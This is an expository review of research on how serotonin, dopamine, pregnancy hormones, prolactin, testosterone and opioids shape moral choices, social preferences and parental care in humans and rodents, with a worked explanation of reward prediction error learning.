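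Alternatively, serotonin may change what people expect from others rather than how much they care about them. This matters most in games of cooperation, because people cooperate more readily when they think their partner will. Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, gave 41 people a single 20 mg dose of citalopram or a placebo before they played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. The citalopram group cooperated more often, by 20 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 37 points. They may have valued their partner's winnings more, or trusted the partner not to betray them.

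Two other studies count against the trust explanation. Moutoussis, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*, gave 74 people citalopram or a placebo for a week and asked them to judge why on-screen partners had split money fairly or unfairly. The team had predicted that citalopram would make people see kinder motives. It didn't, but it did help them refine their judgments as they saw more of a partner's behaviour. Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021), in *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, asked players in a conflict game what they expected their opponent to do. Players depleted of tryptophan were more inclined to respond aggressively when they expected aggression, so depletion seems to have changed how they reacted to a threat.

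Higher serotonin doesn't always make people more lenient. *Tryptophan-enriched diet or 5-hydroxytryptophan supplementation given in a randomized controlled trial* reports that people who took 5-HTP, which the body converts to serotonin, judged characters more harshly for knowingly risking harm to someone, even when no harm resulted. The researchers suggest that 5-HTP may increase empathy with the potential victim. That could fit with harm aversion, but if harm aversion can explain both less punishment and harsher judgment, it can explain almost any result.

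The shock experiment provides the best evidence about how serotonin affects moral choices, because it separates impulsivity from how much weight people give to pain. The fairness and dilemma results come from studies of just 20 and 24 people, respectively. They need a large preregistered replication, especially since the oxytocin trust game result failed to replicate.

### Weeks of treatment

People who take SSRIs for depression or anxiety usually do so for months or years. The available trials don't show that longer treatment makes people more reluctant to cause harm. It should if a higher level of serotonin steadily increased the weight people give to harm.

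| Study | Treatment | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crockett and colleagues | One dose of citalopram | 89 | Higher price for shocks to oneself and to others |
| Hobbs and colleagues | One dose of citalopram | 41 | More cooperation |
| Cerit and colleagues | Tryptophan for 6 days | 47 | No overall effect on rejecting unfair offers |
| Moutoussis and colleagues | Citalopram for a week | 74 | No kinder first impressions of others' motives |
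| Langley and colleagues | Escitalopram for about 26 days | 66 | No effect on moral judgment |

Cerit and colleagues expected extra tryptophan to make people accept more unfair offers, but if anything, people accepted fewer. Seven people accepted every offer in the second session, perhaps because they had worked out that this earned the most money. When the team excluded them, the tryptophan group rejected about 89% of very unfair offers and the placebo group about 72%. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the team decided on the exclusion after seeing how people played, but it certainly does not replicate the citalopram result.

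Some longer studies have been more encouraging. Siegel and Crockett describe one in which two weeks of citalopram made people less self-interested in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Cerit and colleagues cite another in which 15 days of tryptophan made quarrelsome people less quarrelsome.

Langley and colleagues ran the longest study in the table. They gave healthy volunteers either 20 mg of escitalopram a day or a placebo, and used blood samples to confirm that people were taking the drug. The volunteers then completed a large set of tests, including a moral judgment task and the ultimatum game. After the team corrected for the number of tests, the groups didn't differ on any of the social and emotional ones. However, the moral task differed from Crockett's dilemmas, and with about 30 people on the drug, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

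Single doses and longer treatment may have different effects for several reasons. The brain may adapt to the drug, for instance by adjusting how much serotonin it releases. The first dose may have unusual effects because it lowers serotonin in some places. Or the single-dose experiments, some of them very small, may have overestimated the effect. If adaptation is the explanation, a lasting change in the drug level doesn't produce a lasting change in moral choices, and it would be a mistake to infer the values of someone who takes citalopram for ten years from the effects of a single dose.

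### Emotional blunting

Langley and colleagues did find one clear effect of long treatment. In two learning tasks, people on escitalopram showed lower reinforcement sensitivity, meaning past rewards and punishments had less influence on what they chose next. In one of the tasks, they were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. But in the task where the team estimated learning rates, the drug didn't measurably change how quickly people learned from reward or punishment.

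So the volunteers seem to have kept track of which options were good but acted on that knowledge less consistently. This resembles lowering the consistency setting in the formula for choosing between approach and attack. Doya assigned that setting to noradrenaline rather than serotonin, so the result doesn't fit his scheme very well.

Langley and colleagues suggest that lower reinforcement sensitivity may explain the emotional blunting that patients on SSRIs often report. They cite an imaging study in which seven days of an SSRI reduced the brain's response to both pleasant and unpleasant stimuli. The drugs might relieve depression partly by reducing distress, with reduced pleasure as a side effect. The link between reinforcement sensitivity and blunting remains speculative. The healthy volunteers on escitalopram reported more difficulty reaching orgasm, which might reflect reduced pleasure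 but could have other causes.

It is harder to say whether years of treatment change someone's personality. Some studies have found that people with higher serotonin are more harm-avoidant, but we can't predict from a correlation between people what a drug will do to any one of them. Depression itself makes many people withdrawn and indifferent, so a patient who becomes warmer on an SSRI may be recovering an old personality rather than acquiring a new one. A patient who becomes less interested in other people might have a side effect, or depression that the drug hasn't relieved.

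Blunting also needn't mean that a person has lost a value. A woman taking an SSRI who feels little at her daughter's graduation may still have spent years saving for it and may be upset that she feels so little, which suggests the attachment is still there. If she stopped saving and didn't mind, that would be better evidence that the value had weakened. To test whether the drug had erased it, researchers would need to see whether her concern returned after she stopped taking the drug, without her having to form the attachment again. Langley and colleagues followed their volunteers until a week after the tests, when they had tapered off escitalopram, and the questionnaires showed no differences between the groups. But those questionnaires measured things like mood and anxiety, and nobody asked the volunteers whether they still cared about the same people.

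## Dopamine and learning what matters

If any neuromodulator teaches people what to value, it is most likely dopamine. Researchers have a mathematical theory of how it might do this, and they have tested parts of the theory by recording dopamine neurons and switching them on and off. But dopamine also affects how hard people work for things they already want. So when a dopamine drug changes someone's behaviour, they may have learned a new value, or an old value may have become easier or harder to act on.

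### The reward prediction error

The theory grew out of experiments on how animals learn. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats failed to learn about the second cue, even though the outcome followed it too. This effect, called blocking, helped persuade psychologists that learning depends on the gap between what an animal expects and what it gets (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). Kamin's rats already expected the outcome from the first cue, so they learned nothing from the second.

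In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into an algorithm called temporal difference learning. For each situation, the learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from then on. After each step it calculates the reward prediction error:

error = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward it has just received, V(next) is its estimate for the situation it has reached, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor for delay. The learner then corrects its old estimate, at a learning rate of α (alpha):

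new V(now) = V(now) + α × error

Suppose a tone is always followed by a reward of 1 and then by nothing, so V(next) is 0. Let α be 0.5. On the first trial the learner expects no reward, so the error is 1 and V for the tone rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5, so V rises to 0.75. With more trials, V approaches 1.

If an experimenter holds the error signal at zero after the second trial, V stays at 0.75 whether the rewards continue or stop. With a working signal, the first missed reward would produce an error of −0.75 and cut V to 0.375. According to the theory, dopamine carries this error signal and so changes the synaptic strengths that store V.

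Holding the signal at zero differs from removing dopamine. Dopamine neurons fire at a background rate, and in the theory that rate represents an error of zero, while a pause represents a negative error. A brain that suddenly lost its dopamine might respond as if everything had turned out worse than expected, and start to unlearn what it valued.

The term γ × V(next) lets value spread to things that no reward has directly followed. If a light now comes on before the tone, and γ is 0.9, the error when the tone sounds is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. The light's value rises from 0 to about 0.34 before the reward arrives. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) explains that if value suddenly rises and the rise was predictable, the learner had undervalued the situations that led to it. A child could come to like the sound of a key in the door this way, because it comes before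 a parent's arrival.

However, V is an estimate of future reward, which is not quite what people mean by caring about something. A mother may sacrifice a great deal to protect her son without expecting any reward. The theory can describe her only if her son's safety counts as rewarding in itself, or has come to predict things that are.

The equations also don't define what counts as a reward. Steven Byrnes thinks that innate drives determine this and that dopamine carries the result as a training signal. The reward can be abstract. The magazine Asterisk describes young songbirds that memorise an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these signals. So what a songbird finds rewarding depends on factors other than its dopamine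 level, namely a stored memory and the bird's company.

### How well the theory fits

The theory became famous in 1997, when Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared it with recordings from macaques. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. Their firing didn't change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it dropped when the reward failed to arrive. Dudhabhate and Costa describe this pattern as likely one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

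Dopamine responses also depend on when a reward arrives. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) reports that a reward that comes earlier than expected excites dopamine neurons. If a reward comes late, they fire less when it was due and more when it arrives.

Other researchers have manipulated dopamine neurons directly to test whether dopamine causes learning, which recordings can't show. Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking procedure in rats while using light to activate these neurons. The rats learned about the second cue, which they should have ignored. In other experiments, briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome. This is strong evidence that dopamine can cause learning, at least for simple cues in rodents.

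It is less clear what dopamine teaches. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably on its way to a new theory, because several findings don't fit the standard equations:

- Many dopamine neurons don't signal reward prediction errors at all. The pattern is clearest in those that project to the lower part of the striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens.
- Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of about the same value, although the error should then be close to zero.
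- Dopamine helps animals learn that one neutral event follows another, when there is no reward at all.
- If a particular reward loses its worth to an animal, the dopamine response to it drops immediately. In the simple version of the theory, V would fall only after repeated disappointments.

The last of these findings suggests that an animal remembers which reward is coming and checks that memory against its present needs, instead of looking up a single stored value. The lasting disposition to seek food when hungry works in much the same way.

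Other objections concern the details. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) object in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that earlier models assume a fixed set of internal timing signals for each cue, which becomes unworkable as the number of cues grows. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) reports that dopamine in another part of the striatum follows an error based only on what the animal has just been shown, not on its other reasons for expecting a reward.

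Most of these findings still fit the view that dopamine drives learning, and they broaden what it can help an animal learn. An exception might be the discovery in 2013 that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Researchers still disagree about why. Some think the climb reflects motivation, so that dopamine also scales how strongly the animal pursues the reward. Others have shown that a small change to the learning equations would produce the same climb.

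### Wanting without pursuing

If dopamine scales or expresses values, someone short of it could stop pursuing things they still care about. Parkinson's disease offers a way to check this because it destroys dopamine neurons in the midbrain. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of 7,142 patients who had had the disease for more than three years. About 45% were apathetic. About 47% were depressed, though, so a lack of dopamine may not be the direct cause of all the apathy.

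A better test compares the same patients on and off their medication, usually levodopa, which neurons convert into dopamine. *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) reports such a test with 37 patients, who chose whether to make a physical effort, at 30 to 70% of their maximum strength, to earn credits for themselves or for another person. They did less for the other person than for themselves both on and off medication, but the difference was smaller on medication.

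The patients more likely had some concern for others all along, and the medication made it easier to act on. It is unlikely that they learned to care about other people when they took their tablets and forgot again when they stopped. If the concern was there all along, the medication affected its expression or scaling, and the concern itself was stored somewhere else.

This is weak evidence that particular attachments survive a shortage of dopamine. Earning credits for somebody in an experiment is very different from looking after a brother, and patients who stop their drugs for a test have usually taken them for years. A patient who had lived with very little dopamine for a decade would be much more informative. If he asked after his old friends within days of starting levodopa, before he had time to form the friendships again, his brain must have kept a record of them. His doctors would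 still need to check that he wanted to see his friends, since he might remember them without caring about them.

### Gambling on dopamine agonists

Many Parkinson's patients also take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Some develop impulse control disorders, in which they gamble, shop, eat or seek sex in ways that harm them or their families.

The best-known study of how common they are, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, appeared in 2010 and covered 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the team chose patients at random during their scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada, then interviewed them. A drug manufacturer supported the work. The medical news service MDedge reported these rates when the team first presented its results:

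| Disorder | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found similar overall rates of the disorder among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with 15.4% of those on dopamine agonists affected and 6.9% of those not on them.

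Surveys like these can't prove that the drugs cause the disorders, because patients who take agonists may differ from those who don't, but other evidence makes it likely. Doctors also prescribe agonists for prolactinoma, a pituitary tumour, and *Treatment of Prolactinoma* gives rates of 8 to 25% for the disorders in those patients, so they aren't just a symptom of Parkinson's. In one comparison it cites, 8% of patients on agonists showed hypersexuality and none of the controls did. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) linked the disorders in Parkinson's to the dose and the length of treatment. Almost half of the patients in that study had developed one after five years.

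The theory of prediction errors suggests how an agonist might do this. The drug keeps stimulating dopamine receptors whatever happens, so it could mask the pauses in firing that signal a disappointment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bet loses £1 four times out of five and wins £3 the fifth time. The gambler loses an average of 20p per bet, and a learner with a working signal will settle on a V of about −0.2. If negative errors have only half their normal effect, V settles at about +0.33, so the gambler learns from the same wins and losses that the bet is worth making.

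This is only one possible explanation. Witt and colleagues say the causes are incompletely understood, and list weaker self-control and disturbed evaluation of rewards alongside faulty prediction errors. Following patients after they stop taking the drug could help distinguish these explanations. If agonists only strengthen existing urges, the gambling should fade as the drug leaves the body, but if they change what patients learn about the value of betting, it should continue after the drug is gone. In the example, V would stay at +0.33 until the patient placed more bets and lost.

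The evidence is mixed on whether the disorders go away when patients stop the agonist or lower the dose. Witt and colleagues cite one study in which every patient recovered after stopping and 80% recovered on a lower dose. But they also report that up to half of patients still have symptoms a year after stopping, and that in one study 30% still had them after two years. Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders remained common even in patients who had cut their dose by more than half. Among those who stopped completely, the rate was no longer significantly higher than in patients who had never taken an agonist.

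Symptoms that last a year or two would fit the idea that agonists act through learning. A drug that leaves the body in days can't still be scaling anything a year later, unless it has changed the brain in some lasting way. But there are other explanations. Some patients would have had a disorder anyway, as did 7% of the patients in Weintraub's study who weren't taking an agonist. Patients who stop an agonist may also keep taking levodopa, which doctors have linked to these disorders at higher doses. Stopping can itself cause a withdrawal syndrome, and *Rasagiline Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease* lists anxiety, panic attacks, depression and drug cravings among its symptoms. A single *Case Report* from 2026 describes a man with restless legs who, while coming off an agonist, made repeated, impulsive attempts to contact someone he had been close to. He later attributed this to withdrawal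 and said it hadn't been deliberate.

Recovery after stopping agonists is hard to interpret too. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, followed 30 Japanese patients with these or related behaviours, and 18 no longer had them two years later. Changes in medication didn't differ detectably between those who recovered and those who didn't. Since many people seem to get better without changing their drugs, some of the recovery after withdrawal would probably have happened anyway. A randomised trial would settle this, but Witt and colleagues found none that tested reducing or stopping agonists as a treatment.

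Whichever explanation is right, an agonist doesn't determine what a patient will pursue. On the same drug, one patient gambles compulsively, another overeats, and most do neither. Known risk factors include a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol addiction. So the object of the compulsion probably comes from the patient's innate drives, earlier experience and surroundings, while the drug affects how strongly the patient pursues it and perhaps what the patient learns in the process.

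### Sharing money and giving shocks

Researchers have also given dopamine drugs to healthy people to test whether the drugs change how they treat others. Sáez, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans*, used tolcapone, which blocks an enzyme that breaks dopamine down and is thought to act mainly in the frontal cortex and hippocampus. Thirty-five volunteers took tolcapone in one session and a placebo in another. Each time, they divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous recipient, who had no say in the split.

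Sometimes a token was worth $3 to the volunteer and $1 to the recipient, and sometimes the reverse. This let the team separate two motives that usually look the same. Someone who simply wants the recipient to do well should give away more tokens when each token is worth more to the recipient, even if the recipient ends up richer. Someone who dislikes inequality will try to keep the two payoffs close.

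Tolcapone didn't significantly change how much money people gave, which averaged about $48 on placebo and $46 on the drug. But it reduced the average gap between the two payoffs from $87 to $80. The gap narrowed whether the volunteer or the recipient got more money, which wouldn't happen if the drug had made people more generous in general.

The team fitted these choices with a formula. When the volunteer is ahead, it is:

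value of a split = own payoff − *a* × (own payoff − other's payoff)

A second weight, *b*, works the same way when the volunteer is behind. On average, tolcapone raised *a* from 0.39 to 0.49 and *b* from 0.20 to 0.37. If every token is worth the same to both people, giving away $1 costs the volunteer $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so giving is worthwhile only if *a* is above 0.5. A volunteer whose *a* rose from 0.45 to 0.55 would switch from keeping everything to splitting it evenly.

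A single dose of tolcapone barely changed how people differed from one another. Each person's average gap on the placebo accounted for 94% of the variation in gaps on tolcapone, so people who were unusually selfish on the placebo were also unusually selfish on the drug.

Levodopa seemed at first to have the opposite effect to citalopram on how people treat others. In a companion to the citalopram experiment, Crockett and colleagues gave 86 people levodopa or a placebo and had them make the same choices between money and electric shocks. People on the placebo again wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. On levodopa this difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. People on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks in total than people on the placebo did, and they hesitated less when deciding for someone else.

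Levodopa's effect (p = 0.040) was weaker than citalopram's, and the drug didn't significantly change people's aversion to shocking themselves or the stranger when each was analyzed separately. Crockett and colleagues offer two explanations. People may normally hold back because they can't tell how much a stranger will suffer, and dopamine may make them feel less uncertain. Or people may register a shock to somebody else as good news, and levodopa may amplify that response. If the first explanation is right, the drug changed a belief about the stranger, and people could have cared about the stranger's welfare as much as before.

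The tolcapone and levodopa results can be reconciled. Crockett and colleagues point out that giving more weight to a stranger's pain than to one's own is a kind of inequality, so a greater dislike of inequality would reduce it. The Parkinson's experiment also fits this pattern, because those patients favoured themselves and medication moved them towards equal treatment. In all three experiments, more dopamine brought people closer to treating themselves and others alike.

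That pattern may not hold up. *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine’s Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* cites two studies in which levodopa made people more selfish, and concludes that the social effects of dopamine drugs are hard to interpret. *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women* (Oroz Artigas, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that a dopamine agonist made women less generous. Yet *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* describes a trial in which amisulpride, a dopamine receptor blocker, also made women share less with people they loved, while men shared more. Perhaps both too much and too little dopamine reduce sharing in women.

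All these studies measured choices shortly after a dose, so they mostly concern scaling or expression. Eisenegger, Pedroni and colleagues (2013) came closer to testing teaching in *DAT1 Polymorphism Determines L-DOPA Effects on Learning about Others’ Prosociality*. They gave levodopa to 200 men who played a game similar to a repeated trust game. The drug changed how the men learned about their partners' concern for others, depending on which version of a dopamine-related gene the men had. They were learning whether a partner was kind, which is a fact about someone else, although people often grow attached to those who treat them well.

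### Recordings during bargaining

Drugs change dopamine for hours at a time, whereas a teaching signal has to rise and fall within about a second. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of awake Parkinson's patients, which gives researchers a rare chance to measure the chemicals directly. In *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context and value*, Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024) measured both chemicals ten times a second in four patients playing the ultimatum game. The patients accepted or rejected offers of $1 to $9 out of $20. They thought half the offers came from people and half from a computer, but a program generated them all.

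The patients accepted 75% of the computer's offers but only 50% of the supposedly human ones, although the amounts were the same. Dopamine was higher overall when they thought they were dealing with people. It didn't differ between accepted and rejected offers, so it may have reflected the social setting more than any particular decision.

Within a second of each offer, dopamine rose if the offer was better than the previous one and fell if it was worse, much as a prediction error would. A $4 offer would tend to raise dopamine after a $2 offer and lower it after a $7 offer. Serotonin in the same window followed the size of the current offer, regardless of earlier offers.

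Batten and colleagues found no relationship between overall serotonin levels and whether people accepted or rejected an offer. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which lowering serotonin led people to reject more offers. Batten and colleagues scaled each session's measurements separately, so they could compare moments within a session but not people with higher and lower serotonin.

Four patients is a very small sample, even with two sessions each, and all of them had a disease that destroys dopamine neurons. They also knew they wouldn't receive any of the money, so turning down an unfair offer cost them nothing. The recordings came from a single small region, so they don't show what either chemical was doing elsewhere in the brain.

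A newer study from an overlapping team supports part of this. Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, recorded individual cells while surgical patients played a repeated version of the game. Cells that were probably dopamine neurons tracked whether an offer was better or worse than the norm the patient had come to expect, and they did so more strongly when the partner was supposedly human. Batten and colleagues had found no such difference in dopamine's response to changes in the offers. The newer study measured the firing of cells, while Batten and colleagues measured dopamine release, so both results could be right.

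If the newer result holds, dopamine neurons carry a signal that people could use to learn what to expect from one another, and so perhaps what to regard as fair. To show that people do use it this way, researchers would have to interfere with the signal and see whether people stopped adjusting to a new norm.

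## Hormones, opioids and the circuit for parenting

Parental care, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving to AI systems, is one of the few drives whose neurons and hormones can be studied together. In mice, researchers can kill or activate the neurons that parental care depends on, remove a single type of hormone receptor from them, and count their synapses before and after pregnancy. Some hormones temporarily change how these neurons behave, and at least one gives them new connections that remain after the hormone is gone.

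### The galanin neurons

Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while virgin females of laboratory strains often look after them. Males change after mating, but not immediately. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) found in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* that males still attacked pups 10 to 12 days after mating. They had stopped by just before their own litters were due, and about a week later all of them cared for pups. The test pups were unrelated to the males, so the males weren't simply recognising their own offspring.

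Virgin males seem to have a working circuit for care already. Wu and colleagues found that virgin males with a genetic defect in the organ that detects pheromones attacked pups far less than ordinary virgins did, and many gathered the pups into a nest and groomed them.

The team then looked for the neurons responsible and found that neurons containing the neuropeptide galanin, in a part of the hypothalamus called the medial preoptic area, were active while mice cared for pups. They used a virus carrying a toxin to kill about 60% of these neurons. Virgin females that lost more than half of these neurons provided much less care and were more likely to attack pups. Among mated males that lost more than half, only 2 of 14 cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 controls. Killing a similar number of another type of neuron in the same area didn't affect parenting.

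Mothers and mated males that lost these galanin neurons neglected pups but didn't attack them. Caring for pups and refraining from attacking them must therefore be partly separate, and becoming a parent seems to suppress attacks even without these neurons.

In another experiment, the team engineered virgin males so that light would activate their galanin neurons, and switched the light on whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light on and in 18 of 19 trials with it off. With the light on, they groomed the pups. But the light didn't produce the full set of parental behaviours. In fathers, it increased grooming but reduced the time they spent crouching over pups.

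These experiments identify important cells, but they don't show whether care depends on the cells' wiring or their chemistry, because killing a neuron destroys its connections along with its galanin and any other chemical it releases. Most of these neurons also seem to release GABA, a fast transmitter, and Wu and colleagues left open whether galanin itself affects parenting.

*Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. One, in the preoptic area, promotes care for pups, and the other, nearby, promotes attacks on them. The animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between the two groups. As in the lobster's stomach circuit, the wiring makes both behaviours possible and chemistry helps determine which one occurs.

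### What pregnancy leaves behind

Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) found in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* that virgin female mice took about eight minutes on average to retrieve a pup, while females in late pregnancy took about 40 seconds. Females without ovaries did not improve in this way. Females that first met pups in late pregnancy also cared for them well, so practice can't explain the change. Most of the behavioural changes remained a month after birth, when pregnancy hormones had returned to their usual levels.

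The team then deleted the receptor for either progesterone or oestradiol (the main form of oestrogen) from the galanin neurons alone. With either receptor missing, pregnancy no longer improved the females' care, and giving birth didn't make up for the loss.

Recordings from brain slices showed that the two hormones affect these neurons differently. Oestradiol makes them quieter at rest but easier to excite. Progesterone makes them receive more excitatory input and grow more spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses form. The neurons lost their extra excitability soon after birth and returned to their usual resting activity within a month, but the extra spines and inputs remained.

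Adding synapses changes the wiring, so progesterone's effect is close to that of teaching. The connections change during the few weeks when progesterone is high, and the improved care continues after the level falls. Unlike ordinary teaching, this doesn't require the female to have any experience of pups.

But the extra synapses can't be the whole explanation. Females without the oestradiol receptor gained spines and inputs as usual, yet pregnancy didn't improve their care. This is puzzling because oestradiol's own effects on the neurons fade while ordinary mothers go on caring for their pups. Ammari and colleagues suggest that by silencing some neurons, oestradiol may direct the new inputs to those that stay active. If so, females without the receptor might have enough new synapses but on the wrong neurons. Deleting the receptor only after females give birth would help test this. If those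 mothers cared for pups normally, oestradiol would be needed only while the circuit is being built.

Rodents can learn to care for pups without the hormones of pregnancy. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments in which virgin females began caring for pups after repeated exposure to them, even when researchers had removed the females' ovaries or pituitary glands. The change can last for weeks or months. In mice, this learning still involves a neuromodulator, because oxytocin signalling increases.

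Experience also seems to make parental care less sensitive to an animal's chemical state. Hunger can make a virgin female mouse neglect or attack pups, because neurons that drive feeding release chemicals that inhibit the preoptic area. How likely this is depends on her balance of progesterone and oestradiol. But hunger doesn't make virgins attack if they are already used to pups.

All these tests measure a general drive to care for pups, but a ewe becomes attached specifically to her own lamb. She learns its smell in the first hours after birth. When researchers temporarily shut down part of the amygdala during those hours, ewes were later worse at recognising their lambs' smell.

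### Why rat fathers avoid their pups

Mouse fathers of one common laboratory strain retrieve, groom and crouch over pups, while rat fathers of a common laboratory strain avoid them. Stagkourakis, Smiley and colleagues traced this difference to prolactin, a hormone best known for its role in making milk (*A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation*, 2020). A group of neurons in the hypothalamus releases dopamine that stops the pituitary gland from secreting prolactin.

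These dopamine neurons fire together about once every six seconds in male rats, but out of step with one another and about once every two seconds in male mice. When the team used light to drive the neurons at different speeds, the slow rhythm kept dopamine high, while the fast one produced only a brief peak, probably because the neurons couldn't replace their dopamine quickly enough. Male mice had more than four times as much prolactin in their blood as male rats.

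The rhythms differ because electrical junctions connect the neurons in male rats but not in male mice. So a difference in wiring leads to a difference in a hormone, which excites most galanin neurons in the preoptic area.

Stagkourakis and colleagues tested each part of this chain. Deleting prolactin receptors from the preoptic area of male mice made them worse fathers. Imposing the rat's rhythm on mouse fathers cut their prolactin by about two-thirds, and they retrieved fewer pups and built worse nests. When given a choice between their pups and an unfamiliar female in heat, however, they spent about as much time near the pups as control mice did. The lower prolactin may therefore have affected how they acted on their attraction to pups more than the attraction itself. But with only five or six mice per group, the team could have missed a change in attraction.

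Prolactin injections had the opposite effect on rat fathers. Within an hour, they spent more time near pups, crouched over them and groomed them. A new circuit couldn't grow that fast, so the rats' brains must already have been capable of care. But the dose raised prolactin to more than fifty times the level in mouse fathers, so the experiment didn't test whether a mouse's normal level would be enough in rats.

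Prolactin also seems to turn on paternal care without controlling how much care a father gives. Raising it above normal in mouse fathers didn't make them care more. The same injection had no effect on seven virgin male rats, so something about mating or fatherhood must prepare the brain first. That probably isn't a rise in prolactin, because virgin males and fathers had similar levels in both species. Jamieson and Kohl still list the change from attacking pups to caring for them among the least understood parts of fatherhood.

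### Human parents

Researchers can't delete hormone receptors from human parents, so they rely mainly on brain scans and hormone measurements. Jamieson and Kohl report widespread changes in the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's synapses, in women who become mothers. These changes track hormone levels and correlate with how mothers respond to infants and how attached they are to their own babies. Some persist long after pregnancy. In one study, changes in progesterone and oestradiol during late pregnancy predicted how sensitive women were as mothers.

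These findings resemble the results in mice, but they are much weaker evidence. A scan can't show whether a change in volume comes from new synapses, lost synapses or something else. Women whose hormones change in a certain way may also differ in other ways that affect how they treat a baby.

Pregnancy hormones can't be necessary for parental love in people, because fathers and adoptive parents love their children too. Contact with a child may change these parents' brains, as contact with pups changes the brains of virgin rodents. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain*, a 2025 review, describes research on fathers and foster parents as much newer and less cohesive than research on mothers. It also concludes that hormonal changes after birth help to establish parental behaviour rather than maintain it, which fits the results for progesterone in mice.

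### Testosterone and generosity

Popular accounts often link testosterone to selfishness and aggression, and small experiments seemed to support this. In *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (2009), Zak, Kurzban and colleagues gave 25 men a testosterone gel on one occasion and a placebo on another. Sixteen hours after the gel, their total testosterone was about 60% higher. The men then proposed ways to split $10 and named the smallest offer they would accept from someone else.

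The team defined generosity as the gap between what a man offered and the minimum he would accept himself. This gap was 27% smaller when the men were on testosterone. But the result depended on a one-sided test (p = 0.035) that treated 200 decisions by the same 25 men as independent, which overstates the evidence. Other small studies had conflicting results, and in one, testosterone made women's offers more generous.

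*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger trial. The researchers gave 1,000 men either testosterone or a placebo through the nose and had them start a series of games and tasks about 30 minutes later. The results supported none of the nine main predictions the researchers had specified before looking at the data.

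| Change on testosterone | Zak and colleagues (25 men) | Dreber and colleagues (1,000 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to someone who could reject it, out of $10 | 45 cents lower | 5 cents higher, not significant |
| Gift to someone who had no say, out of $10 | 22 cents lower, not significant | 4 cents lower, not significant |
| Response to unfair offers | Minimum acceptable offer 13 cents higher, not significant | 1.5 percentage points more rejections, not significant |

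In the larger trial, the data were compatible with anything from a 9-cent fall in offers to a 19-cent rise, so a fall of 45 cents is very unlikely under those conditions. The conditions differed, though, because Zak's men played many hours after their dose. Dreber and colleagues also studied only men and only a single dose. They cite a trial in which 200 women past menopause took testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks, which also found no effects on similar tasks.

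Testosterone could still affect values by changing the brain during development. Jamieson and Kohl describe studies in which giving male rodents oestradiol or a hormone made from testosterone led to more attacks on pups later and changed synapses in a region that promotes such attacks. There is little sign of a similar effect on generosity in people. Dreber and colleagues cite a study in which testosterone in the umbilical cord at birth didn't predict economic preferences later in life. But a single measurement at birth could easily miss an effect of puberty.

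### Blocking opioids

The brain makes its own opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine. *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis*, a 2024 review, explains the theory that these chemicals support attachment. In this theory, good company releases opioids and feels pleasant, while isolation lowers them and feels like drug withdrawal. Substantial evidence from animals supports this, and rodents and monkeys seem to need one type of opioid receptor to form attachments.

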